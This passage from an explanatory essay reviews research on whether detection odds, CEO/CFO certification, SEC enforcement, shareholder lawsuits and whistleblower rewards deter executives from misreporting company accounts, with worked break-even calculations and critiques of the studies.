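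But the 28% applies only to people whom the SEC or the DOJ had already pursued. Of the 1,738 restatements that Correia and Klausner examined, 232 (13%) led to an SEC case. If 13% of caught officers face a case and 28% of those go to prison, fewer than 4% of caught officers go to prison. An officer would then have to value avoiding the sentence at about $370 million for misreporting not to pay. That figure is too high for deliberate fraud, because many restatements correct honest mistakes that no regulator would pursue. The right figure for a guilty officer is between $49 million and $370 million, which is probably more than most executives own.

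Disgrace may therefore deter executives more than prison does, since it can follow any public exposure, even one that leads to no charge. An officer who would give up $13.7 million to avoid public humiliation is deterred at 25% without any threat of prison. Both disgrace and prison are less of a threat to an officer who expects to blame his staff successfully.

### Which way the errors run

Of the $10.1 million average gain, $8 million is paper profit on shares that the officers had not sold before discovery. An officer who escapes detection keeps that profit only if he sells while the price is still inflated, or if the business eventually achieves the results it falsely reported. If neither happens, his average gain is $2.1 million. His loss if caught also falls, to $18.7 million, because it no longer includes the paper profit. The break-even point then drops from 38% to 11%, and misreporting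 no longer pays at any of the three probabilities in the table. An officer with a large holding that he cannot sell therefore has much less reason to misreport than the average suggests.

The sample also includes people who may have done nothing wrong. Amiram and colleagues call all 499 officers "perpetrators", but nobody had accused those in the restatement sample, and courts had dismissed nearly half of the class actions. Leaving out the dismissed suits reduces the share of class action defendants who came out ahead from 24.1% to 14%. Of all the officers who came out ahead, 93% kept their jobs, which one would also expect if their boards had found them innocent. The headline share therefore overstates how often liars come out ahead even when they are caught.

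Other choices understate the losses. Amiram and colleagues could not put a dollar value on prison, so they excluded officers whom the DOJ was investigating. These were nine of the 116 people named in the SEC cases, and they may have faced the worst consequences. A risk-averse officer would also decline to misreport at a detection probability somewhat below the break-even point, since he could lose his career and much of his savings.

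The sample consists of the restatements with the biggest price falls. They lowered the share price by an average of 16%, compared with about 0.6% for the average restatement. Officers at most restating companies therefore lose much less on their shares than officers in the sample, although they probably gained less too.

The sample predates the clawback rule that took effect in 2023, but the rule would not change the average gain much. Bonuses contributed only $0.6 million to it, and recovering all of them would lower the break-even point from 38% to 37%.

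Officers also differ widely in ways that averages don't show. Amiram and colleagues calculated how many would have profited from misreporting if each had known his own gains and losses in advance.

| Detection probability | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 55% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All officers | 78% | 63% | 55% | 47% | 40% | 28% |
| SEC cases | 70% | 35% | 22% | 14% | 8% | 3% |
| Class actions | 79% | 67% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 26% |
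| Restatements | 78% | 63% | 55% | 51% | 46% | 35% |

Raising the detection probability from 5% to 25% would make misreporting unprofitable for nearly half of the officers in the SEC cases, but for fewer than a quarter of those in the restatement sample. Better detection therefore seems to deter misreporting most when detection has serious consequences. Even near-certain detection would not deter some officers. They kept their jobs, and most of them held few shares or worked for companies whose share price fell little.

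### Why longer maximum sentences may add little

In 2002, Congress doubled the maximum sentence for a false report from 10 years to 20. Raising the maximum has little effect on officers who expect a much shorter sentence, and the jail sentences that Karpoff and colleagues recorded averaged 4.3 years, well below even the old maximum. Many of their cases, however, predate the change.

The formula gives another reason for doubt. Suppose the detection probability is 25%, 13% of caught officers face an SEC case and 28% of those go to prison. A misreporting officer then has about a one in a hundred chance of prison. With an average sentence of 4.3 years, his expected prison time is about two weeks. Doubling every sentence would add another two weeks but leave his expected financial loss unchanged. Doubling the detection probability to 50% would add the same two weeks and also double the expected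 financial loss, from $6.7 million to $13.4 million, which exceeds the average gain.

The later years of a long sentence also weigh less when an officer decides whether to misreport. The officers in the sample were 50 years old on average, so the second decade of a 20-year sentence would begin after they turned 60. If an officer discounts the future by 10% a year, that second decade counts only about 39% as much as the first. Much of the harm to him, such as losing his career and reputation, comes with the conviction itself.

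The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the research on ordinary crime, concludes that lengthening already long sentences does little to deter it. Executives may fear prison more than most offenders do, since even a short sentence would be a catastrophe for a finance chief, but that is not a clear reason to prefer a 20-year maximum to a 10-year one.

Long maximum sentences may still deter misreporting indirectly, by persuading more subordinates to testify, as at HealthSouth, and so making conviction more likely.

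### What an officer learns from not being caught

The calculation so far assumes the officer knows the probability of detection. In reality he has to guess how good his auditors, board and regulators are, and he learns from experience. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) uses this idea to explain why very large frauds are more common than one might expect.

The sizes of detected frauds roughly follow a power law: when x is large, the share of frauds larger than an amount x is approximately C × x^(−ζ). C is a constant, and ζ determines how quickly frauds become rarer as their size increases. If ζ were 1, frauds above $1 billion would be a tenth as common as frauds above $100 million. If fraud sizes instead followed a bell curve centred on small frauds, billion-dollar frauds would hardly ever occur.

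In the model, a manager does not know whether his monitor is effective. Each time he misreports without being caught, he becomes more confident that the monitor is weak and misreports by a larger amount. The frauds that last longest therefore become the largest.

Suppose an officer thinks there is an even chance that his monitor is effective, in which case it catches 30% of misreporters each year, or useless, in which case it catches none. After n years without detection, his belief that the monitor is effective is

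**0.5 × 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.5 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.5)**

At first he estimates a 15% chance of being caught in the coming year. After one year without being caught, his estimate falls to about 12%, and after four it is below 6%, although the monitor has not changed. If his gain stays at $4 million and his loss if caught at $30 million, the expected sanction in the first year is $4.5 million, so he would report honestly. But if he misreports once anyway, perhaps under pressure to meet a target, and escapes, the expected sanction for the next year is about $3.7 million, which is less than his gain, so misreporting pays.

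In this model, better detection at some companies can embolden officers at companies without effective monitors. If an effective monitor caught 60% of misreporters each year instead of 30%, the officer would initially put his chance of being caught that year at 30%. After four years without being caught, he would be almost certain that his monitor was useless and would put the chance at 1.5%. Effective monitors would still catch 97% of misreporters within four years, so the perverse effect is a reason to extend enforcement to every company, rather than to weaken it.

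Frauds may also grow for reasons other than learning. An officer who postpones a $2 million cost this year must record it next year, when he may need to hide $4 million to meet his target. Another explanation, from Celentano and colleagues, is that companies build up the misstatement gradually because falsifying accounts quickly is disproportionately difficult, requiring more forged documents and more people to cooperate. In their data, detected spells of misreporting had lasted 4.6 years on average.

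Colleagues can also learn to cover for each other. In an experiment described by the European Corporate Governance Institute, participants whose pay frequently depended on results began to cover for colleagues who had covered for them. Once they began colluding, they rarely stopped, and they kept misreporting even in periods when it earned them little. If finance departments behave the same way, an officer who gets away with misreporting becomes more confident and also harder to catch, because the people who could report him now have something to hide.

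## Testing whether certification changed financial reports

The break-even calculations suggest that many officers could profit from misreporting, but they can't show whether certification made officers more honest. An ideal test would have required a random half of public companies to certify their reports in 2002, exempted the rest, and compared the two groups' accounts a few years later.

Researchers usually estimate the effect of certification with a difference-in-differences test, which compares the change at companies covered by a new rule with the change at similar companies that aren't. Suppose the share of companies reporting inflated profits fell by 5 percentage points among those that had to certify and by 3 points among those that didn't. The estimated effect of certification would be a 2-point drop, provided the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

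The 2002 reforms left almost no companies for such a comparison. The SEC's June order covered only the largest companies, but the agency extended certification to the rest on 29 August, so smaller companies were exempt for only about nine weeks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a new regulator for auditors, stopped audit firms from selling many consulting services to their audit clients, and required reports on internal controls. Meanwhile, the stock exchanges changed their listing rules, the SEC's budget grew, and investors who had just lost money on Enron and WorldCom were probably reading accounts more sceptically.

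*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 studies of the act. It concludes that financial reporting appears to have improved after 2002, but that the research on what caused the improvement is weak.

### Share prices around the August 2002 deadline

The first researchers to study certification looked at share prices, which react within hours, whereas accounts take years to accumulate. They used event studies, which measure how far a share's return on a given day differs from what the market's movement would predict:

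**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here α and β describe how the share has usually moved with the market. If a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, and the market gains 2% on the day the company certifies, the expected return is 2.4%. If the share actually gains 2.9%, its abnormal return is 0.5%.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) applied this method to the 688 companies that had to certify by 14 August 2002. They found no significant price reaction when companies certified, and none on 15 August for those that had missed the deadline. More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the others were already in bankruptcy or had well-publicised accounting problems. Yeager, in *FSU researcher*, quotes Haslem as saying that the market had already sorted out which companies were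 good or bad.

The Dow Jones index rose 260 points on the day of the deadline, and Lahart (2002), in *It's helped -- a lot*, partly credited the SEC's order. An event study subtracts market-wide rises, which is usually sensible because they can have many causes. But if certification had reassured investors about large companies in general, this subtraction would have removed much of the effect the study was meant to detect.

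Other researchers did find an effect on individual shares. *CEO's/ CFO's swearing by the numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reported positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies that certified by the deadline. Returns were higher at companies that were under investigation, had used Arthur Andersen as their auditor or recognised revenue aggressively, where investors had most reason to doubt the accounts. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices also narrowed, a sign that traders worried less about what insiders knew.

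### Hirtle's study of banks

Banks are a useful test case because outsiders find it hard to value their loans. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied the 42 bank holding companies that the SEC's order covered. She found an average abnormal return of 0.3% to 0.6% on the day a bank certified.

In a 2005 revision with 40 banks, Hirtle estimated a certification-day return of 0.2% to 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Banks that certified at least five days early still gained 0.8% to 1%, and the first two, which certified on 31 July, gained more than 2%. Banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, perhaps because investors expected them to follow. Adding this rise to each bank's own certification-day return gave 0.85% to 1%, or up to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

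The result depends heavily on 31 July, and in the first version of the study the rise among the other banks that day was mostly not significant. But Hirtle found no significant abnormal returns on the same dates at the 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, so general good news about banks is an unlikely explanation. Among the covered banks, returns were larger at those with more business and commercial property loans, which are especially hard for outsiders to assess.

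Hirtle then ran a difference-in-differences test on analysts' profit forecasts. Relative to the 25 other banks, analysts disagreed less about the banks under the order from late 2002 to the end of 2003 than they had before the order. But by then the 25 others had to certify too, so the test compares banks that certified in August with banks that began soon afterwards. This makes it weak evidence of a lasting effect.

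Hirtle also tested officers' reporting more directly by comparing the main second-quarter figures in the banks' earnings releases with those in their later quarterly reports. The figures matched in every case, so having to sign did not lead these officers to correct what they had already announced. They may have had nothing to correct, or they may have taken more care from the start, since most banks announce their profits in July, when the officers already knew about the order.

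### Why the market studies disagree

Griffin and Lont (2003), in *Taking the Oath*, argued that researchers should not expect prices to move in one direction. If certification reassures investors about half of all companies and alarms them about the other half, so that half the shares rise 1% and half fall 1%, the average return is zero even though every share has moved. They therefore measured the size of each company's abnormal movement and ignored its direction:

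**|company's return − market return| ÷ the usual variation in that difference**

They compared 645 companies' movements in the summer of 2002 with their movements in the summers of 1995 to 2001. Movements were unusually large around the SEC's order, Congress's passage of the act and the SEC's proposal to extend certification. They were also unusually large around certificates filed on 14 August, but not around those filed on other days.

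Griffin and Lont also criticised the methods of Bhattacharya and colleagues, who had found no change in volatility. To judge whether movements on certification day were unusual, Bhattacharya and colleagues divided them by an average that included the days around certification, which makes a real effect harder to see. They also did not account for earnings announcements that fell on the same dates.

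Griffin and Lont's dates also do not isolate the effect of certification. WorldCom disclosed its false accounting on 25 June, so their three-day window around the order of 27 June includes the reaction to that news. The vote in Congress was on the whole act, not only certification. Larger price movements also do not mean greater trust. In a letter to the SEC in May 2003, Griffin attributed them to investors' uncertainty, and possibly confusion, about what certification and the related rules would cost.

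This explains how Griffin and Lont could find an effect when Bhattacharya and colleagues found none. Hirtle's result could be true of banks but not of companies in general. The conflict between Bhattacharya and colleagues and Chang and colleagues is harder to explain, because both looked for a rise in price after the same order. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that the methods in this literature differ too much for anyone to reconcile the results.

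Even if the price effect was zero, officers may have changed their behaviour. Suppose investors thought a company was 99% likely to certify and expected its shares to fall 20% if it did not. Certification would then raise the price by only about 0.2%, because investors already expected it. Investors might also have expected more honest reports but thought the cost of complying would cancel out the gain.

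A rise in share price would not prove deterrence either. The August certificates covered reports that companies had already published or were about to publish. A price rise would show that investors were relieved the officers were willing to sign, and that willingness is information about the existing accounts. Deterrence concerns what officers do in later quarters, which only the accounts for those quarters can show.

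### Company accounts before and after 2002

Researchers look for accrual manipulation in published accounts by estimating "discretionary" accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that did not arrive as cash. A common method, the modified Jones model, predicts a company's normal accruals from its size, its growth in cash sales and its stock of property and equipment, and treats the remainder as discretionary. If a company reports $100 million of profit and $80 million of cash flow, its accruals are $20 million. If the model predicts $18 million, the other $2 million is discretionary. The estimate is too rough to prove manipulation at any one company, because an honest company with an unusual year would show a remainder too, but averages over thousands of companies can reveal a trend.

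*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that discretionary accruals fell after the act and the SEC's certification requirement, and that companies included losses in their profits more quickly than gains, which accountants call conservatism. Researchers measure conservatism by checking whether a year's profit reflects a fall in the share price that year, which signals bad news, more fully than it would reflect a rise.

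Other studies in Coates and Srinivasan's review had similar results. Accrual manipulation rose steadily from 1987 to 2002 and then fell significantly, although an increase in real earnings management partly offset this. Fewer companies managed their earnings to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Restatements rose sharply after the act, mostly because companies and auditors looked harder for errors, and then fell just as sharply.

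The evidence is mixed. Wilson, of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, used discretionary accruals to study more than 4,000 companies from 2000 to 2005 and found no improvement. A University of Hawaii doctoral thesis, *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, tried to isolate the effect of the SEC's certification order. It reported less upward manipulation after the order, but the result held under only one of two alternative ways of calculating accruals. Companies that certified late did not consistently inflate their profits more than the others.

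Where the figures did improve, certification is only one possible cause. Postponed costs must eventually be recorded, so heavy manipulation around 2000 would have lowered accruals a few years later even without certification, and this may explain some of the improvement. Conservative accounts are also not necessarily more accurate. A finance chief who fears prison may set aside too much for bad debts, which understates profit but is less likely to get him sued than overstating it.

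*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to manage earnings upward than companies whose officers did not. But honest officers have less to fear from signing, so the difference may reflect who chose to certify rather than any effect of certification on financial reports.

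The act's rules on internal controls gave researchers a better test because companies with a market value below $75 million were at first exempt from reporting on their controls. According to Coates and Srinivasan, a 2010 study by Peter Iliev found significantly lower discretionary accruals in 2004 at companies just above the threshold than at those just below it. Officers on both sides of the threshold had to certify their reports, so certification alone cannot explain the difference.

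The best evidence that the act itself improved accounts therefore concerns control reports rather than signatures, which weakens the case for relying more on signatures. Cunningham (2025) made that case in testimony to a House of Representatives hearing in June 2025, arguing that regulators should put the accuracy of financial statements ahead of formal reports on controls and give officers' certificates more weight than "audit boilerplate". Certificates are cheaper than control reports, but researchers have not shown that they could improve accounts as much.

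### Certification in India and Japan

India's Companies Act of 2013 required the chief executive and finance chief to certify annual accounts but not quarterly results, so researchers could compare the two. In *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, Shette and Kuntluru (2025) examined the reported profits of 4,128 companies for two years before the act and two years after it.

The researchers looked for a minor form of misreporting, in which a company raises its reported profit just past a round number. A company that earned 398 million rupees might report 401 million, which changes the second digit from nine to zero. If many companies do this, zero appears as the second digit more often than Benford's law predicts, and nine less often. Benford's law is a formula for how often each digit appears in many kinds of naturally occurring figures. It predicts that the second digit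 will be zero about 12% of the time and nine about 8.5% of the time.

Annual profits departed significantly from these percentages before the act but not after it. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. The same companies reported both figures, so a general change in the economy or in managers' attitudes would probably have affected both.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing certification itself, but it has weaknesses. The act also changed much else in company law, including the rules for auditors, who normally check annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones. A deviation can stop being statistically significant without shrinking much. And officers who stop rounding up profits by 1% may still commit larger frauds, which this test would not detect.

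Japan's version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is harder to learn from. It took effect for financial years ending on or after 31 March 2009, during the global financial crisis. It also required managers' certificates and audited reports on internal controls together, so *Accounting Conservatism and Income Smoothing after the Japanese Sarbanes–Oxley Act*, which covers listed companies from 2007 to 2010, cannot separate their effects.

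The SEC's proposal for half-yearly reporting could allow a comparison in the United States like India's, because officers of companies that opted in would no longer certify first- and third-quarter reports. Researchers could then check whether the uncertified quarters showed more signs of manipulation. But companies would choose whether to opt in, and officers with something to hide might be more eager to do so. The SEC could avoid this problem by admitting companies in random order over two or three years.

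### Whether signing makes people more honest

A signature might also work without any threat, by making the signer think about honesty when he could lie. If so, the timing of the signature might matter. The two officers sign their certificates when the report is ready to file, after the staff have settled the estimates. An officer who had to promise honesty before the work began might make different decisions.

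For several years a well-known paper seemed to support this idea. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported three studies in which people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one, a car insurer asked customers for their odometer readings, which they had a reason to understate because people who drive more usually pay more. According to Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists who check published research, the data covered 13,488 policies, and customers who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more than those who signed at the bottom.

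In a laboratory study from the same paper, 101 people earned $1 for each puzzle they said they had solved. Signing at the top of the claim form seemed to cut the share who exaggerated from 79% to 37%. That would have been a remarkably large effect from just moving the signature line.

In 2020 the five authors and two colleagues, Kristal and Whillans, published six further studies that failed to reproduce the laboratory results. They also found that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which should not happen if the insurer had assigned customers to the groups at random. They suspected that the random assignment had failed, and they published the data.

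Anonymous researchers who examined the file found signs of something worse, and Data Colada published their evidence in August 2021:

- Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, but not one had driven more than 50,000. Real mileages cluster around a typical value.
- The earlier readings included many round numbers, as people's own estimates do. The later readings, from the experiment itself, did not.
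- Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in one typeface and half in another. Readings in the first typeface had near-copies in the second, each higher by less than 1,000 miles.

Data Colada concluded that somebody had fabricated the data with a random number generator, but could not tell from the file who had done it. Three of the authors had asked the journal on 22 July to retract the paper, according to a statement by one of them quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The journal retracted it that year. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Data Colada presented evidence that somebody had also tampered with the puzzle study by moving participants' results from one group to another.

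The retraction removes the evidence for signing at the top. It leaves open whether promises of honesty ever work, because most of these studies compared two positions for a signature rather than comparing signing with not signing.

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested oaths on a much larger scale. In the experiment, 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Some took one of 21 oaths first, and others took none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced only about one significant result in 21 tests at the usual 5% threshold. Mazar and Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted paper, also co-wrote this one, but the experiment was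 new.

An honesty oath can therefore have a modest effect, but the wording matters, since the other 11 oaths made no significant difference. The experts Zickfeld and colleagues consulted could not predict which oaths would work best. The SEC wrote its certificate to establish legal responsibility, so it may not also work as a reminder to be honest.

An oath is probably more effective in the game than in a finance chief's job. A player knows exactly what he earned, so he knows when he is lying, whereas a finance chief can persuade himself that 4% is a fair estimate of bad debts. The player risks only a small sum, and no colleagues or investors expect him to reach a target. He also takes the oath before he decides what to report, while the finance chief signs afterward.

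In some ways, the certificate should deter lying more than the player's oath does. The finance chief signs publicly in his own name and could go to prison for lying, while the player is an anonymous volunteer. But the player takes his oath only once, whereas a finance chief signs two certificates for each of four reports a year. After five years he has signed 40, with the same wording each time, and the signature may no longer make him stop and think.

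## Testing whether enforcement and lawsuits deter

The risk of getting caught or sued varies much more between companies than the duty to certify does. Some companies have an SEC office nearby, the SEC spends more checking some industries than others, and courts in some states make it harder for investors to sue. Researchers have used these differences to test whether companies misreport less where the risk is greater.

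### What a count of restatements measures

Most tests count restatements, but a company restates only after somebody finds the error, so fewer restatements can mean less misreporting or less checking. Suppose 10% of companies misreport and 30% of those have to restate, so the restatement rate is 3%. The SEC then starts checking accounts more thoroughly. Misreporting falls to 6%, but half of the misreporters now have to restate, so the rate is still 3%. A researcher might conclude that the extra checks had no effect, although they reduced misreporting by two-fifths.

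The same arithmetic makes some results more convincing. If companies restate less where the SEC checks more, better detection can't be the reason, because it would increase restatements. If companies restate more after a court makes lawsuits harder to bring, investors' lawyers are unlikely to have started finding more errors.

Counts of SEC cases are harder to interpret because they also depend on which companies the agency chooses to pursue. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* cites evidence that a company's distance from an SEC office and the career concerns of SEC lawyers influence that choice.

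### Companies near an SEC office

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, studied 331 companies that announced restatements between January 1997 and June 2002. They kept only corrections that lowered profit, because the others were less likely to involve deliberate misreporting. For each of the 985 US counties with at least one company headquarters, they calculated

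**misreporting deviation = county's share of restating companies − county's share of all public companies**

A county's deviation is zero when its share of restatements equals its share of companies, such as 10% of each. Counties more than 100 km from the SEC's headquarters and its five regional offices were three and a half times more likely to have a restatement than nearer ones. The difference per company was probably much smaller. New York state, for example, had 9.27% of public companies and 7.52% of the restating ones, about a fifth less than its share of public companies. California's share of restating companies was about an eighth more than its share of public companies.

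Kedia and Rajgopal suggest two reasons why distance from an SEC office might matter. Executives near an office may know more about what the SEC is looking for, because they meet its staff or hire lawyers and accountants who used to work there. Executives may also know that the SEC saves time and travel money by investigating nearby companies. Among companies that restated, the SEC was more likely to pursue those closer to its offices.

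The SEC had opened the last of its offices in 1954, so it did not choose their locations in response to the frauds of the 1990s. But companies near New York and Washington differ from those in Silicon Valley, which was at the centre of the 1990s technology boom and is several hundred kilometres from the Los Angeles office. Kedia and Rajgopal allowed for differences between counties, such as size and growth, and got similar results when they included the SEC's smaller district offices, such as the one in San Francisco. Some other difference between the places could still explain part of the gap.

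There were also fewer restatements in counties where the SEC had brought more cases before 1997. Seeing their neighbours punished may have deterred executives there, or the SEC may already have caught the local offenders. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Nguyen and Nguyen, in *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance*, addressed the problem of location by studying SEC office closures, which changed companies' distance from the SEC without the companies moving. After the closures, insider trading increased at companies near the closed offices, relative to similar companies that were unaffected. Insiders trade for their own benefit and can be penalized personally, so this is evidence that individuals respond to the SEC's presence, although insider trading is a different offence from misreporting.

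### Review budgets and punished rivals

Spending on oversight is another measure of scrutiny. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews company filings through offices that each cover a group of industries. The reviewers can't punish anyone, but they can question a company about its filing or tell it to make amendments, and they provide many of the enforcement staff's leads. Blackburne (2014), in *Regulatory Oversight and Reporting Incentives*, matched unpublished data on the offices' staffing and salaries from 2003 to 2012 with 22,434 annual observations of 4,509 companies.

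When a company's review office had more resources, the company was less likely to issue a report that it later had to restate. Moving from the bottom tenth of oversight to the top tenth reduced the probability by 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points, more than half of the 4.1% average. Few companies, though, would ever experience so large a change in oversight.

Several features of the test make deterrence a plausible explanation. The SEC prepares its budget more than a year in advance, so the budget cannot be a response to unexpected events in the year it covers. Blackburne left out restatements that the SEC had prompted, compared each company with itself over time, and found no effect after assigning companies to offices at random. Blackburne also found no effect from the previous year's budget, which should have mattered if the reviews worked mainly by teaching companies the rules.

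The SEC does not publish the budgets of its review offices, so it is less obvious how officers would know their own office's budget. Blackburne suggests they could infer it from slow replies, job advertisements and former SEC lawyers. The sample deliberately includes honest mistakes, so some of the improvement may come from officers taking more care rather than lying less.

Blackburne also found smaller discretionary accruals under closer oversight. However, the SEC uses discretionary accruals to help choose which companies to examine. An officer who knows this has a reason to keep accruals small and misreport in some other way, so this result is weaker evidence of honest reporting than the fall in restatements.

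Officers may also learn from what happens to their competitors. *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, by Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal, examined companies after the SEC or investors had taken action against another company in the same industry. The data covered 474 SEC actions and 1,111 class actions from 1976 to 2006, according to the law firm Stoll Berne's *Study Finds Class Actions Deter Financial Wrongdoing*.

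On average, each of the other companies cut its discretionary accruals by 14% to 22% of its average return on assets. A company that normally earns $50 million a year on assets of $1 billion would cut them by $7 million to $11 million.

Isolated actions in an industry had no effect, so Jennings and colleagues concluded that deterrence probably requires sustained enforcement. If they are right, the fall to 16 public-company actions in fiscal 2026 should weaken deterrence, and companies' accounts for the next few years will test that prediction.

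Their result could have causes other than deterrence. Inflated accruals eventually reverse, and the SEC is most likely to bring several cases in an industry where many companies have inflated theirs, so accruals there would have fallen afterwards even if the cases had frightened no officers. Companies that had exaggerated their profits to keep up with a dishonest rival would also have less reason to do so once the truth about that rival came out.

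### The Silicon Graphics ruling

The best-known test of private lawsuits began with a case against Silicon Graphics, a California computer company. According to Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard, its shareholders claimed that misstatements about its performance had inflated the share price and that insiders had profited. On 2 July 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, decided in that case what counted as the "strong inference" of scienter that investors must show under the 1995 act.

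Courts in New York accepted evidence that an officer had a motive and an opportunity to deceive. The Ninth Circuit required facts pointing to "deliberate recklessness", the strictest reading of any appeals court. Before the act, it had let investors simply assert scienter, so it went from one of the easiest places to bring a class action to one of the hardest.

Hopkins (2012), in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices*, used the ruling for a difference-in-differences test. More than 85% of securities class actions end up in the district where the company has its headquarters, so companies based elsewhere could serve as the comparison group. Newspapers covered the decision widely, which made it likely that executives knew about it. In simplified form, the test is

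**probability of restatement = a + b × West + c × After + d × (West × After) + other characteristics**

West equals one for a company based in the Ninth Circuit and zero otherwise. After equals one for reports issued after the ruling. The estimate of interest is d, the additional change in the West.

Hopkins counted a restatement as deliberate if the company's announcement mentioned fraud, the SEC disclosed an investigation, or investors sued. He expected the strongest effect at the companies investors were most likely to sue, which he defined as biotechnology, software, computer hardware, electronics and retail companies with more than $100 million of assets. After the ruling, the probability of a deliberate restatement at such companies in the West rose by nearly 3 percentage points relative to similar companies elsewhere. Counting lawsuits as a sign of deliberate misreporting should have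 made it look rarer in the West, because investors filed fewer suits there after the ruling.

The same group of companies also began to record revenue more aggressively. Hopkins looked for growth in unpaid customer bills beyond what sales growth could explain, which can mean that a company has recorded sales too early. The increase was equivalent to $13.5 million of extra revenue at the average company, or 3.7% of its quarterly revenue. These companies had been more cautious than companies elsewhere before the ruling, and were about the same afterwards. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have restrained them until the court reduced it.

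The published version of *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Hopkins 2018) found that the increase in restatements was concentrated at companies whose shares did worst when the court ruled, where suits were most likely to have merit. This suggests that the prospect of a well-founded suit had kept officers at these companies honest.

The restatement data are weaker than the study's design. The database Hopkins used in 2012 begins in January 2000, so it misses restatements announced before then. Deliberate restatements roughly doubled as a share of all reports both in the West and elsewhere, and the difference emerged only after he controlled for the companies' other characteristics. His four-year period also covers the technology boom and crash, both of which hit the West especially hard. To check for this, he moved the supposed date of the ruling earlier and later, and the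 effect on revenue faded as the date moved away from July 1999. He could not run the same check for restatements with the data he had.

### Lenient courts and a contrary result

A test that depends on one ruling has a further problem, which Franke, Huang and Li, in *Securities Law Precedents, Litigation Risk, and Misreporting*, point out. Three other appeals courts also decided accounting cases in 1999, so the comparison companies may have faced a change in legal risk too. Franke and colleagues instead collected 438 appeals court decisions from 1996 to 2018 and measured each court's leniency as

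**leniency = number of dismissals upheld so far − number of dismissals overturned so far**

A separate estimate covers cases that alleged breaches of accounting rules. When an appeals court upheld one more dismissal of such a case, trial judges in its area became 6.92% more likely to dismiss a pending suit. Companies that had misreported were also less likely to be sued.

Misreporting increased as well. Three additional upheld dismissals raised by about 23% the odds that a company would issue accounts it later had to restate, an increase of roughly 2 percentage points from an average of 9.82%. The result remained when Franke and colleagues left out the years around prominent rulings, including Silicon Graphics, so it did not depend on that case.

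Leniency affected misreporting only when a plaintiff could not easily infer what the managers had intended, and made no difference to clear fraud. A finance chief who cuts his bad-debt estimate from 5% to 4% might consider the local court's attitude, since he can claim to have believed the lower figure. One who books billions of dollars of operating costs as assets, as WorldCom's did, could expect investors to win the argument about intent even in a lenient court.

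Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Does Shareholder Litigation Risk Cause Public Firms to Delist?*, studied the effects of the Silicon Graphics ruling and reached a different conclusion. They estimated that the ruling reduced class actions in the Ninth Circuit by 30%, but found no increase in earnings management, whether they measured discretionary accruals, unusual cuts in spending or cases of accounting misconduct. Companies in the West also became less likely to leave the stock market. If they are right, many of the suits that disappeared had been a cost to companies without making their accounts more honest.

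Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. Hopkins's high-risk companies in the West made up only about 6% of his observations, so an average for the whole region could hide even a large change among them. But averaging can't be the full explanation, because Hopkins also found that restatements increased at the average western company. He found that discretionary accruals rose at both high-risk and other companies too, which conflicts with the other study's finding on accruals.

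The conflicting findings on misconduct are easier to explain. Lawsuits help to expose misconduct, so a fall in lawsuits can hide an increase in it if researchers count only the cases that come to light. The findings of Franke and colleagues also suggest that weaker lawsuits may encourage doubtful estimates but not outright fraud, in which case restatements would increase while the count of serious cases barely changed.

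The evidence therefore suggests, on balance, that lawsuits have some deterrent effect, mainly because Franke and colleagues found one across many rulings and two decades. The effect seems modest and is strongest when an officer has a plausible excuse.

### Paying people to report fraud

Since 2011 the SEC has run a whistleblower programme, created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which pays people for information about violations of securities law. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The programme made misreporting more likely to be detected without increasing the penalties for it.

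The programme covered all US public companies at once, so researchers again had to find a comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state law to find one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts that paid people for reporting financial fraud against the government. If one of these states' pension funds owned shares in a company, false accounts at that company could count as fraud against the state. Employees of these companies already had a financial reason to report fraud, so the federal programme should have changed less for them.

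Berger and Lee wanted to avoid counting only detected frauds, so they used the F-score, which estimates the probability of a misstatement from a company's accruals, performance and financing. The estimated probability fell by 12% to 22% at companies for which the rewards were new, compared with companies that state laws already covered. If about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, a 17% reduction would prevent it at nearly two of every hundred large companies.

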